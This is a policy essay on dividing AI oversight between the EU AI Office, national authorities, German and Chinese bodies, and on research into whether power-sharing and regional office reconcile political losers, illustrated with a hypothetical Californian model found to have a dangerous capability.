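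Centralizing the work in the Commission has its own drawbacks. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, preferred a mixed design in which a Commission department would work with one or more arm's-length agencies. The AI Office is instead part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The office is also small for its task, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

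The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. On August 29 the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Asking for information is among the mildest of the Commission's powers, so these cases are little evidence of whether it would stop a large company from selling a model.

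### Member states that have not done their part

*Art. 70 AI Act* (ai-act-law.eu) requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale, and one notifying authority. The latter approves the private bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Member states had to name both authorities by August 2, 2025.

In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reported that nine states had named both authorities, twelve had done part of the work and six had named neither. By November, 16 of the 27 states had not finished, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on Politico. Six of them had no authority and ten had made only a provisional choice. The other eleven states had completed the formalities. The institute lists Hungary as finished, but the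 Commission's November figures do not.

The number of authorities ready to work could be higher than eleven, because Spain set up a specialized AI agency in 2023 but had not completed the formalities by June. It could also be lower, because a state can name an authority and then fail to staff it.

In Bednar's terms, the states that are late in naming an authority have been shirking, and there is a judicial safeguard against this. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against them, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, and these can end in fines. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open proceedings.

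But in July the EU had already postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Among its reasons were delays in setting up national authorities and in producing technical standards. National governments vote in the Council, which had to approve the postponement, so those that had missed the deadline for setting up their authorities helped decide the consequences. The Council safeguards governments against encroachment by Brussels, but here it also let them neglect their duties more easily.

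Shirking can also lead a state to give up a power willingly. After the Commission criticized Estonia's delays, the minister responsible, Liisa Pakosta, said that central oversight at EU level would be the best solution, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She also blamed the EU for changing the law while states were preparing to apply it. For a country of about 1.4 million people, central oversight may be the sensible choice. Subsidiarity would allow it, since the test is whether the lower level can do the job.

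### Germany and its *Länder*

The AI Act lets each member state organize its own authorities. Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, and Finland did the same with its regulators for energy, transport and medicines, among others. The Finnish design is close to what Ostrom's work suggests, because the people who already inspect power grids will also inspect the AI that runs them.

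Germany could have relied on its *Länder*, the 16 regional governments, to oversee AI. Under the constitution, they normally carry out federal laws. They already check many of the products on sale and have their own data protection authorities. Novelli and colleagues considered these authorities for the role but warned that privacy specialists might not fully address AI's broader effects. They favoured a centre of AI expertise inside an existing body, such as the federal banking or network regulator.

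In February 2026 Germany's federal cabinet adopted a draft law that would make the network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, both the market surveillance authority and the notifying authority. Other bodies would keep some supervisory tasks. In June the draft still needed approval from both chambers of parliament, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. State governments vote in the Bundesrat, so they have a say in the law even though it gives the main role to a federal agency. The states' data protection authorities can still act when an AI system misuses personal data.

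Germany, which has a long tradition of regional administration, thus decided to put most of this work in one federal office. This suggests that when expertise is scarce, technical powers tend to move to the national level even in federations. Germany did not try giving the job to the *Länder*, so its decision does not show that they would have done it badly.

### China's local experiments

China also gives central and local bodies different roles, but the centre decides how long local bodies keep theirs. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who describes local officials who "develop models of their own" while top leaders control which models spread. Shenzhen and Shanghai, for example, each adopted rules to promote their AI industries in 2022, a year before the national government issued its interim measures on generative AI.

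Under those measures, a company needs approval before it offers the public a model that could influence public opinion. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration reviews the application first and passes it to the national office, which makes the final decision. A company that builds a service on an approved model usually only has to register it with the local office. According to the Cyberspace Administration, 302 services had completed the national procedure by the end of 2024, and local offices registered 105 others that year. Reviewers check for political content as well as safety, so these figures are weak evidence of how carefully anyone tests for catastrophic risk.

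China's central government can quickly spread a successful experiment across the country or end a bad one, whereas nobody can make Texas copy California. But a Chinese province holds its powers by delegation, with no independent court or opposition party to protect them, so it could not act for long against a danger that national leaders preferred to ignore. A German *Land* or an American state is a better safeguard because the national government cannot simply dismiss its officials.

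Wu argues that the technology industry has become a third regulator in China and the United States, and that it often uses differences between local governments to advance its own interests.

### A dangerous capability found after release

Suppose Larkfield, the invented Californian company, has sold its model in the EU since March and has its legal representative in Dublin. Larkfield offers its own chatbot, and an unrelated firm in Munich has used the model to build a scheduling tool for hospitals. In September, a Dutch academic finds that a simple trick makes the model break into hospital networks. No criminal has used the trick yet. Suppose also that Germany has enacted its draft law.

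Larkfield may not have to file an incident report, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to actual harm, such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and so far there has been none. Larkfield must still assess and reduce the model's risks. If it signed the code of practice, it has also promised to update its report to the AI Office when it learns that the report is no longer accurate. If it did not sign, the AI Office might hear nothing from the company until harm occurs, such as the failure of a hospital's computers.

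The academic can complain to a national authority, but that authority has no power over the model. The Munich firm can complain directly to the AI Office because it builds on the model. The Act's scientific panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert. But the German authority may not learn of a problem even after the AI Office does. When Larkfield reports an incident involving one of its own high-risk systems, the AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based. Here that country is Ireland, even if all the affected hospitals are in Germany.

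The AI Office would test the model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the same depth of access as an employee, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can also make Larkfield switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer during at least the past 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have worked with leading developers, so the AI Office may have to choose between the most experienced evaluators and the most independent ones.

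Larkfield might also receive conflicting orders. The US Commerce Department could bar foreign nationals from Larkfield's model, as it did with Anthropic's in June, while the Commission was demanding access for European officials. The AI Act cannot settle a conflict with American export law.

The power to halt depends on which product is involved:

| | Larkfield's model | Larkfield's chatbot | The Munich firm's tool |
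|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests it | AI Office | AI Office | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Who can stop it | Commission can request withdrawal, or order urgent interim measures | AI Office can order withdrawal | Bundesnetzagentur can order withdrawal |
| Who hears the appeal | EU courts | EU courts | German courts |

Larkfield could stop all three on the same day by shutting off access to the model, provided it had never let anyone download a copy. The Commission's powers are weakest over the model itself. If Larkfield refuses to shut off access, Article 93 lets the Commission only request a withdrawal, although it can fine a company that ignores the request.

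The July implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, but only if it first has evidence of an apparent violation. The Commission could argue that leaving a known danger in place violates Article 55. Larkfield could reply that the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to order what the Act only allows it to request. Until the EU's courts settle the point, a developer that wants to keep selling has an argument for delay.

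The Bundesnetzagentur can take the Munich tool off the market, but not the model or the chatbot. It can ask the AI Office to act against the chatbot, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Anthropic had far less time to comply with the American order in June. The AI Office could reply the day it is asked, but the Bundesnetzagentur cannot act alone in the meantime.

The two levels can also disagree. Suppose the AI Office accepts Larkfield's promise to add a filter and closes the case. The Bundesnetzagentur finds the filter too weak and withdraws the Munich tool, while the French authority leaves a nearly identical tool on sale in Lyon. Under the Act, other member states have three months to object to the German order, and if one does, the Commission decides whether the order was justified. The Commission would then be judging a dispute about a filter its own AI Office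 had already accepted.

Larkfield could challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Munich firm would go to a German administrative court, which could refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice. The two cases could proceed at the same time and reach different findings about the same model. A hospital that thought the AI Office had done too little would have no comparable appeal. The Bundesnetzagentur would be entitled to an explanation if it had asked the AI Office to act, but it could not overrule the AI Office's decision.

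### Whether layers blur responsibility

Critics can use the same incident to argue that several layers of oversight leave nobody responsible. If criminals attack a hospital in December, the AI Office can point out that overseeing the hospital's tool was Germany's job, the Bundesnetzagentur can point out that it had no power over the model, and Larkfield can point out that it followed the code, so voters would not know whom to punish. The law firm CMS warns in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that such a decentralized system may lead to fragmented regulation.

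Overlap can also make each body less careful. Suppose one regulator, working alone, misses 30 percent of dangerous models. If a second regulator is equally good and works independently, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent will get past both. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and now misses 60 percent, 36 percent will get past both, which is worse than with one careful regulator. Adding the second regulator helps only if each misses less than about 55 percent. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, but two regulators who both rely on the developer's own test report will often make the same mistakes.

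Defenders of divided powers reply that responsibility becomes unclear when several bodies hold the *same* power and none has the final say. Many bodies can look for dangers as long as one has the duty to act and the others must tell it what they find. The EU's July amendments moved in this direction by giving the AI Office exclusive authority over certain systems and a deadline for answering national requests. If the AI Office declined to act and a hospital was then attacked, investigators could find out who had asked it to act and what reasons it gave for declining. Responsibility can also be unclear when oversight is left to national government alone, as in the United States, where several agencies took part in the informal approval system of 2026 and the framework behind it remained secret.

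Giving each level a clear duty to act makes it easier to find out who failed, but national authorities may still check less carefully because they expect the AI Office to catch the worst dangers. The AI Office may in turn rely on developers' reports, since its 36 evaluators cannot repeat every test.

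## Why people who lose a political contest accept the result

However a country divides AI oversight, some people will have to live with decisions they opposed. Supporters of dividing power often hope it makes such defeats easier to accept. Political scientists have studied acceptance of defeat mostly in elections, where researchers know who lost and have asked voters much the same question for decades.

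*Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) defines *losers' consent* as losers' willingness to accept the result, recognize the new government's right to carry out its policies, and obey those policies. Winners have an obvious reason to support a system that has just put them in power, although they can still damage it by abusing that power. Losers, however, might refuse to hand over power, defy new laws or revolt, as some did when they stormed the legislatures of the United States and Brazil.

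### Why defeat makes people less satisfied

Christopher Anderson and four co-authors set out the main theory in *Losers' Consent* (2005). In their account, people whose party loses can expect years of laws they like less, so the political system is worth less to them. Defeat also makes people angry or disappointed, as it does football fans, and some of that feeling carries over to the system that produced the result. Martini and Quaranta (2019), in *Political support among winners and losers*, mention another mechanism from the book, in which people adjust their opinion of the system to fit their own position in it.

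These mechanisms suggest different remedies. If losers mainly fear bad policies, a share of power should help because it limits what the winners can do, but if they are mainly upset, time might help as much. *The development of the winner-loser gap* (Dawson, 2026) cites studies in which losers were still less satisfied several years after an election, when most of the anger should have faded. It also cites a study using the Super Bowl and the World Cup that found little evidence that emotions from contests outside politics affect satisfaction with democracy.

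Hostility between parties seems to matter. Tomic and colleagues found no substantial difference in satisfaction between winners and losers who felt little hostility towards rival parties. Among the most hostile, the difference was about 0.5 on a five-point scale. This looks like an emotional effect, but people who hate the other party may also expect worse policies from it.

### How large the gap is

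The *winner-loser gap* is the difference in satisfaction with democracy between people who voted for a governing party and people who voted for another party. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how satisfied they are with the way democracy works in their country. Anderson and his co-authors compared 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries, using surveys from 1999 and 2000. According to *Losers’ Consent*, a summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, losers were less supportive than winners on every measure, including belief in the core principles of democracy. Anderson's team argues that defeat has a stronger effect in new democracies because people there have not yet learned to lose.

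Dawson combined seven survey projects, with 1.24 million responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. About 934,000 responses came from people who had voted for a winning or losing party, and the rest from people who had abstained. Dawson converted the answers to a satisfaction scale from 0 to 1 and compared winners with losers in each year, adjusting for age, gender, education and country. The gap grew from 5.5 to 10.3 percentage points. Most surveys offer four answers, from "not at all satisfied" to "very satisfied", so each step is worth 33 points and the average gap is now about a third of a step. Winners' satisfaction stayed fairly stable, while losers' satisfaction fell and became hard to distinguish from that of people who do not vote.

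Dawson then tested two possible reasons for the gap's growth. One was that democratic institutions had weakened, as measured by an index of fair elections and freedom of expression and association. Within countries, the index tended to fall over time, and the gap was wider when the index was lower. Together, these relationships account for about 27 percent of the growth, or 1.3 of the 4.8 points, with an uncertainty range of 15 to 47 percent. This fits the policy explanation, since a government that faces fewer checks can do more harm to its opponents. But something else, such as an economic crisis, could have both weakened institutions and alienated losers.

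Political polarization, the other possible reason, accounts for an estimated 17 percent of the growth. The margin of error runs from −14 to 57 percent, so polarization may have contributed nothing, or more than institutions did.

Dawson did not follow the same people over time, and in countries where power often changes hands, many of today's losers were recently winners. Countries also differ a great deal. In Britain, losers became much less satisfied while winners changed little. In the United States, both groups became less satisfied, but the gap shrank slightly because winners' satisfaction fell slightly more, so a shrinking gap can be a bad sign.

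### What narrows the gap

Political scientists often contrast majoritarian systems, in which one party usually governs alone, with consensus systems, which share power through proportional elections and coalitions. Proportional elections might soften defeat because they give more parties at least some seats, whereas a single-seat district has only one winner (Farrer and Zingher 2018). Anderson and Guillory (1997) compared eleven European democracies in *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy* and found that losers were more satisfied in consensus systems than in majoritarian ones, while winners were less satisfied.

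Martini and Quaranta tested the idea on nearly 295,000 people in 30 European countries between 2002 and 2015. On a scale from 0 to 10, losers were on average 0.7 points less satisfied than winners, but the gap ranged from 0.22 to 1.28 across countries. The Netherlands, Switzerland, Finland and Belgium had some of the smallest gaps, while Cyprus, Hungary, Croatia, France and Spain had some of the largest. Losers were about one point more satisfied in the most consensual systems than in the most majoritarian ones. Unlike Anderson and Guillory, Martini and Quaranta found no difference in winners' satisfaction between systems.

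However, when a country's institutions became more or less consensual, the gap between its winners and losers did not change consistently. Perhaps institutions changed too little in 13 years for an effect to show. Or perhaps a Dutch habit of compromise explains both the country's coalitions and its small gap, in which case another country could copy the coalitions without getting the small gap. New Zealand offers a better test because it switched from majoritarian to proportional elections in the 1990s. Martini and Quaranta cite a study in which losers' consent rose after the switch. *Consensualism, Democratic Satisfaction, Political Trust and the Winner-Loser Gap* (van der Meer and Kern, 2019) reports another study, in which voters came to see the political system as more responsive but did not trust the government more.

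Van der Meer and Kern reviewed two decades of this research and found the evidence mixed. The political scientist Arend Lijphart had reported in 1999 that the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers was more than 16 percentage points smaller in a typical consensus democracy than in a typical majoritarian one. Several later studies found no such difference, and the effect tends to disappear when researchers test particular institutions, such as proportional elections, one at a time. In one study they quote, voters whose party was a junior partner in government gained no more satisfaction than voters whose party only had seats in parliament. Satisfaction depended on whether the party had any seats and whether it controlled the government. Giving people a minor share in a decision may therefore do little to satisfy them.

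Good government raises satisfaction but may not narrow the gap between winners and losers. Martini and Quaranta found that both groups were more satisfied where officials were effective and honest and the rule of law was strong, but they gained about equally, so the gap stayed the same. They cite an earlier study by Stefan Dahlberg and Jonas Linde that reached the opposite conclusion. Dawson's finding about weaker institutions also seems to conflict with theirs, but Dawson measured electoral democracy instead of the quality of administration and covered many countries outside Europe. A reform that makes losers more content is worthwhile even if it makes winners more content too.

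In *The costs of electoral fraud*, Fortin-Rittberger, Harfst and Dingler (2017) studied 48 elections in 29 countries, using outside observers' assessments of how fair each election was. They found that voters on the winning side were more satisfied with democracy than those on the losing side only where elections were reasonably clean, although they had expected winners to care little about fraud. From the cleanest elections to the most fraudulent, the chance that a voter was "not very satisfied" with democracy rose from about 25 to 35 percent, and winners became as dissatisfied as losers.

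Direct democracy lets people who lost an election still defeat the government in a referendum. Leeman and Stadelmann-Steffen (2022), in *Satisfaction with Democracy*, compared 101 regions of the United States, Switzerland, Germany and Austria. They found that direct democracy can reduce the gap in satisfaction between election winners and losers, but did not find that it makes people more satisfied in general. A referendum also creates losers, some of whom will have voted for the government.

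### Whether losing office causes the gap

Parties that enter government are usually popular, so winners might be more satisfied than losers simply because many people share their views. Tomic and colleagues found some evidence for this in 35 elections. Winners were 0.33 points more satisfied on a five-point scale, but the gap fell to 0.19 points after the researchers accounted for the size of each voter's party.

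To separate the two explanations, *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* (Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues, 2024) examines elections after which nobody could be sure who would govern. Voters knew how popular their party was, but only learned whether it would be in government when the parties announced a coalition. If being in government causes the gap, the gap should open then. The researchers found three suitable cases in 389 surveys, from Norway, the Netherlands and Iceland, and compared people interviewed just before the announcement with those interviewed just after.

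Tomic and colleagues used the same approach in two other countries. In New Zealand in 2017, most people expected the National Party to stay in government, but a smaller party chose to join Labour instead. In Chile in 2021, Gabriel Boric defeated José Antonio Kast in a close presidential election while a survey was under way. The Chilean survey did not ask about satisfaction with democracy, so the researchers used trust in government instead.

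| Cases | Change among winners | Change among losers |
|---|---|---|
| Norway 1997, Netherlands 2012 and Iceland 2017, combined | Fell by 0.32 | No clear change |
| New Zealand 2017 | No clear change | Fell by about 0.25 |
| Chile 2021 (trust in government) | Rose by about 0.25 | No clear change |

The changes are roughly in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Every row shows a different pattern. The combined result for the three European countries is the most damaging to the theory, because winners became less satisfied after learning who had won and losers did not. But the margin of error for losers runs from −0.29 to 0.36, while the gap in the Netherlands after the announcement was only about 0.2 and Norway had no clear gap. A real drop among losers could therefore have gone unnoticed.

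The results from New Zealand and Chile have weaknesses too. Daoust and colleagues left New Zealand out of their own study because people there returned their questionnaires by post, so it was unclear when they had filled them in. National's voters had also expected to win, and having a victory taken away may hurt more than an ordinary defeat. In Chile, the interviews ended two months before Boric took office, so people were rating a government that he did not yet lead.

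Losing office may well cause part of the gap, but these studies do not establish how much. If much of the gap comes from belonging to an unpopular minority, giving losers a share of power would address only part of their dissatisfaction.

### Whether satisfied losers are committed

Many researchers treat a wide gap in satisfaction between winners and losers as a sign that losers do not consent. Tomic and colleagues object that some disappointment is inevitable in a democracy, and that a dissatisfied loser may still follow the rules. To measure support for the rules more directly, they asked people whether the will of the majority should always prevail, even over the rights of minorities, and whether it is good to have a strong leader who bends the rules to get things done. Winners agreed slightly more often than losers with both, but these differences were only about a third as large as the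 difference in satisfaction, and hostility towards rival parties did not widen them.

This is reassuring, but the questions measure only part of losers' consent. A loser who wants to protect minorities from the majority may still accept an election result and obey the new government. Averages can also hide the people who matter most, because a few thousand losers are enough to storm a legislature. And van der Meer and Kern found very few tests of whether democracies need satisfied citizens to survive, as many political scientists believe.

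Tomic and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might support democratic rules whether they have won or lost. They may believe in the rules, or they may see that today's winners will lose one day and that their rivals could then use any extra powers against them. The second reason applies only if people believe that winners and losers could soon change places, which is harder to believe after repeated defeats. Anderson and his co-authors found that support for the political system falls as people keep losing, especially sharply after the second defeat in a row. This suggests that hope of winning matters, although people whose support has fallen may still follow the rules.

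An invented example shows how hope of winning later and power-sharing could each keep a losing party committed to accepting the result. Suppose that governing for one term is worth 50 to the party, and that one more election will follow. If the party tries to seize power, it has a 30 percent chance of governing for both terms, but it loses 20 whether or not it succeeds. The attempt is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. If the party accepts defeat, it gets nothing this term and has a chance *p* of winning 50 in the next. Accepting is better if 50*p* is more than 10, which means the party's chance of winning the next election must be above 20 percent.

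Now suppose the two sides share power, so each term is worth 35 to the winner and 15 to the loser. Accepting defeat is worth at least 30 over the two terms, even if the party has no hope of winning. But if the chance of seizing power rises from 30 to 60 percent, the attempt is worth 40. The party will then accept defeat only if it has a better than even chance of winning next time.

The surveys barely measure this last influence, the gain from refusing to accept defeat. An individual voter cannot seize power and has little to gain from trying, but a party, an army or a large company might be able to seize power and benefit from it. The research shows that losers are usually less satisfied and that most of them still support democratic rules, but not that sharing power would keep the commitment of a loser who could gain by breaking the rules.

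Evidence from post-Communist countries suggests another limit. Holding seats in parliament may give the losing side confidence in that institution without reconciling it to the system as a whole. Former ruling parties there had lost a system that guaranteed them victory, and their voters supported democracy less than other people did. Yet those voters had at least as much confidence in parliament as others, perhaps because their parties could use it to keep fighting for their cause.

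## Whether regional power reconciles national losers

A party that loses a national election may still govern a region. Supporters of regional power hope this keeps losers loyal to the system. They argue that regional office lets the party pass laws and spend money as its voters want, so national defeat harms it less. In their view, office also gives the party something to protect and a base from which to win next time. They therefore expect it to follow the rules instead of defying the national government or trying to break away.

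Suppose a Californian wants strict rules for AI developers and Congress passes lax ones. If California has its own stricter law, that voter may feel safer and resent the defeat less. But state power won't help if the voter's opponents also run California, if Congress has barred the state from acting, or if the danger comes from a developer that California cannot regulate. Even a voter who feels safer might still want the state to defy Congress.

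### Dissent by governing

The law professor Heather Gerken makes a well-known version of the argument in *The Loyal Opposition* (2014). The title is a British term for a party that opposes the government without being disloyal to the country. Gerken argues that Americans usually try to keep minorities loyal by giving them rights, above all the rights to speak and vote. The majority gives up little by granting these rights, because it can ignore what a minority says and outvote even a minority that has its fair share of votes.

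State and local governments also let minorities put their views into policy, which Gerken calls "dissenting by deciding". Supporters of same-sex marriage had marched and written editorials for years before Massachusetts and San Francisco began issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples. Opponents then had to act to stop the policy, and everyone could see what it looked like in practice. Massachusetts also reformed health insurance before Congress passed a similar national law. Gerken even sees a benefit in patronage, because city jobs and contracts gave immigrants in places like Chicago and Boston a stake in the political system.

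California's frontier AI law is an example of this kind of dissent, because once it was enacted, anyone drafting a federal bill had to decide whether to override it.

Congress can find a way to overrule almost any state policy. Gerken does not think states need protection from this, and considers it an improvement on the days when states could invoke their sovereignty to defend slavery and segregation. But it also makes regional power less reassuring, because a Californian who fears what Congress will do next knows that it could override the state's AI law too.

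Gerken admits that dissenters govern only when they happen to control the right body at the right time, and that governing forces them to compromise. The evidence is also mostly about causes that spread from a few states to the nation. People whose cause is spreading have a reason to stay in the system, so we can learn little from these examples about people who keep losing nationally.

### Voters who lose the country and win a region

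Singh, Karakoç and Blais (2012), in *Differentiating winners*, followed the same German voters through the 2010 regional election in North Rhine-Westphalia. Winning made voters more satisfied with democracy, and the effect extended beyond the region. The most important factor was whether a voter's party was in government.

The setting suits the question because the state's new governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens, were in opposition nationally. But German state governments vote in the Bundesrat, and this election ended the national government's majority there. The two parties' supporters may have been more satisfied with national democracy because their parties had gained national power. An American governor has no vote in the Senate, so winning the governorship of California might do less to satisfy voters whose party lost nationally.

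Singh and colleagues conclude that the experience of winning makes people more satisfied, apart from any policies they expect. Daoust, Plescia and Blais later tested a similar idea by asking people whether they thought their party had won. They found no evidence that this perception explains why people who vote for governing parties are more satisfied. Their test was about parties in government, not regional victories, but it makes the pleasure of winning a less convincing explanation.

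Winning a single parliamentary seat can also soften a national defeat. *Electoral outcomes and support for Westminster democracy* (Ridge, 2021) used post-election surveys from Australia, Canada and Great Britain. Among people whose party had lost nationally, those whose party won their constituency were more satisfied with democracy. They were also slightly more likely to believe that it matters whom people vote for or who is in power, but these differences were not statistically significant. A constituency has a representative but no government of its own, so the study shows that people value local victory or representation, but it doesn't show whether they value regional authority.

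*Losers' and Non-voters' Consent* (2016), however, cites an earlier study by Henderson of the same three countries, in which winning the constituency had no consistent effect.

In Britain's 2015 election, voters whose party won their constituency but lost nationally were about as satisfied as Conservative voters whose party won both. Many of them supported Labour or the Scottish National Party (SNP), which took nearly every seat in Scotland. Ridge (2021), in *Citizens' democratic attitudes*, suggests that SNP supporters had never expected to govern Britain and saw the result as proof of Scotland's influence. They could be content with the election and still want Scotland to leave the United Kingdom.

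American research is more relevant to the dispute over AI law because American state governments have wide powers. VanDusky-Allen and Utych (2021), in *The Effect of Partisan Representation at Different Levels of Government on Satisfaction*, asked people to imagine living in a state where one party ran the state government and either the same party or its rival ran the federal government. The researchers chose the parties at random and asked people to rate how satisfied they would be with American democracy, from 0 to 10. They analysed answers from 310 students and 886 people recruited online. The table compares people whose party controlled at least one level of government with those whose party controlled neither.

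| The respondent's party controls | Students | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| State government only | No clear effect | 0.9 points higher |
| Federal government only | 1.2 points higher | 1.1 points higher |
| Both | 2.2 points higher | 1.8 points higher |

The strongest evidence in this research that regional power reconciles national losers comes from the online sample. Having their party in charge of a state government made up for nearly half of what people lost when it was shut out of both levels. The effect was largest among strong supporters of a party. But the respondents were reacting to a sentence about an imaginary state, which is quite different from living under a president they fear.

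VanDusky-Allen and Utych looked at national surveys taken after two elections. After Barack Obama's victory in 2008, Republicans in Republican-run states were more satisfied than Republicans in Democratic-run states, by about half a point on a four-point scale. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, Democrats were no more satisfied in Democratic-run states than in Republican-run ones. The researchers suggest that the tumult of the 2016 election may have left Democrats dissatisfied wherever they lived. If so, people may get less comfort from regional power the more a national defeat alarms them. Two elections are too few to establish this, and people in Democratic and Republican states also differ in other ways.

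A fair contest may also help reconcile losers. Ridge (2024), in *Fair Elections, Representation, and the win-loss Satisfaction with Democracy gap*, found that winners were more satisfied with democracy than losers in both national and regional elections. Believing that the election was fair and its result representative narrowed this gap, but only for national elections. Someone who loses a vote in Congress on AI might therefore care more about how Congress reached its decision than about which powers California keeps. The study did not directly compare the effects of fair procedure and regional power.

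Other evidence for regional power is less direct. In *The political geography of satisfaction with democracy*, Willumsen and Riera find that distance from the national capital lowers people's satisfaction less in federal and decentralized countries. Their study covers more than twenty countries over 25 years, but it compares places rather than winners and losers.

### Losers with local strength but no local power

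In *Down and Out* (2019), Sharan Grewal and Steve Monroe studied the first free elections in Egypt and Tunisia after the Arab Spring, using surveys from before and after the votes. Supporters of losing parties became most disillusioned with democracy where those parties were strongest. Grewal and Monroe think these people had overestimated their parties' national support because so many of their neighbours shared their views, and were shocked when they lost. In later elections, support for candidates from the old dictatorships also rose more in these areas.

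Grewal and Monroe suggest that decentralization could have kept such voters committed to democracy, since their parties would have won power locally. This is a plausible inference, but they did not test it. Neither country had elected regional governments at the time, so Grewal and Monroe could not compare national losers who had won a region with similar losers who had not. Regional power could even make the problem worse, because a party that governs a region and hears mostly from supporters there might become still more confident that the nation agrees with it.

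People could easily make the same mistake about AI. If Congress rejected strict rules because voters elsewhere wanted something different, a Californian surrounded by supporters of those rules could conclude that the industry had bought the result.

### From regional office to national power

Regional office can also keep a party committed by improving its chances in the next national election. Michel (2024) tests this in *The Subnational Roots of Democratic Stability*, using close races for governor and other top regional offices in Latin America between 1990 and 2021. Chance largely decides who wins a close race, so parties that barely won should otherwise resemble parties that barely lost. Opposition parties did 17 percentage points better in the next national legislative elections in states they had narrowly won.

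Across 84 democracies, Michel finds that when opposition parties controlled more regional and local offices, legislatures and courts constrained national leaders more, and leaders violated the constitution less. Mass protest in defence of democracy was also less common, which Michel takes as a sign that oppositions were working through institutions instead of protesting. Michel's explanation is that governors and mayors strengthen their party because they control budgets and appointments and can show voters how it governs. A stronger opposition can also more easily keep the loyalty of its members of parliament, who might otherwise defect to the president.

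These results are about parties, and Michel did not ask anyone whether they accepted defeat. But they bear on the hypothetical losing party that would accept defeat only if it had more than a 20 percent chance of winning the next election. A gain of 17 points in a state it governs could well raise its chances above that threshold. The same budget, staff and publicity could also help it resist a national government. That resistance protects the system if the government is trying to weaken democracy, which is the danger Michel studies, but weakens it if the state is defying a lawful act of Congress.

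### Why a floor can increase conflict

In *National Conflict in a Federal System*, Gordon and Landa challenge the idea that federalism calms national politics. In their mathematical model, the national government sets a minimum standard, and each state benefits from strict rules elsewhere. States can exceed the minimum but not go below it, so a high minimum constrains those that want looser rules. Those states also have less need for a high minimum because they already benefit when stricter states exceed a low one. Both effects give them more reason to oppose a strict national rule.

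In a simplified version, the two regions each require some weeks of AI testing, and each week in one region is worth *k* = 2 to the other. On its own, the cautious region would choose 8 weeks and the relaxed one 4. Under a single national rule, the cautious region would want 10 weeks and the relaxed one 6, because each would also count the benefit of the other's testing. Under a floor, the cautious region still wants 10, but the relaxed region wants no more than 4 because its neighbour will test for at least 8 weeks anyway. The gap between their preferred rules is therefore 6 weeks under a floor, compared with 4 under a single rule.

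Now suppose the national rule is 7 weeks and either region can spend money on lobbying and lawsuits to change it. At that point, an extra week costs the relaxed region about 1 under a single rule but 3 under a floor, so it fights harder under a floor. The cautious region gains 3 from an extra week under a single rule but only 2 under a floor, so it fights less. If moving the rule by *c* weeks costs a region *c*²/2, and each region chooses its best response to the other, the total they spend on the fight is:

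| National rule before the fight | Spending under a floor | Spending under a single rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 6 weeks | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 7 weeks | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 8 weeks | 6.5 | 4.0 |

A floor causes less conflict than an equally strict single rule when it is low, and more when it is high. In this example, the best floor (6 weeks) and the best single rule (8 weeks) lead to the same amount of spending, so they are equally divisive.

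Gordon and Landa warn against treating conflict as proof that institutions have failed. People can complain more loudly about a system that serves them better. With the rule at 7 weeks, the relaxed region fights a floor harder than a single rule, even though the floor leaves it 2 points better off before counting what it spends on the fight. Losers' consent depends more on whether they fight through courts and elections or by refusing to obey, and the model does not distinguish between these.

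The model also assumes that stricter rules in one state help the others. If they mostly harm the others, states with looser rules have a reason to oppose California as well as Congress.

### When state politics is national politics

Regional power can console national losers only if they value winning the region separately from winning the country. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach doubts that many Americans still do. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Is democracy declining in the American states?*, Grumbach describes state parties as branches of two national networks. When a different party takes over a state, policy can change sharply even though public opinion has hardly moved. Legislators listen to activist donors and copy successful policies mainly from states that their own party runs. Voters whose party wins California may therefore see that victory as part of a national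 contest they are still losing.

Winning parties can also use states against their opponents. Grumbach found that Republican-run states had weakened democracy by changing things like how they run elections and draw districts. The losers there have less chance of winning next time, which takes away one of their main reasons to accept defeat. Michel found the opposite in other democracies, where regional power has mostly helped oppositions restrain national leaders. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on whether the party that holds the region wants to protect democratic rules.

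Grumbach also objects to Gerken's hopes for racial minorities, pointing out that racial inequality is greater now than before power began moving to the states in the 1970s. This is weak evidence against Gerken, because so much else has changed since then.

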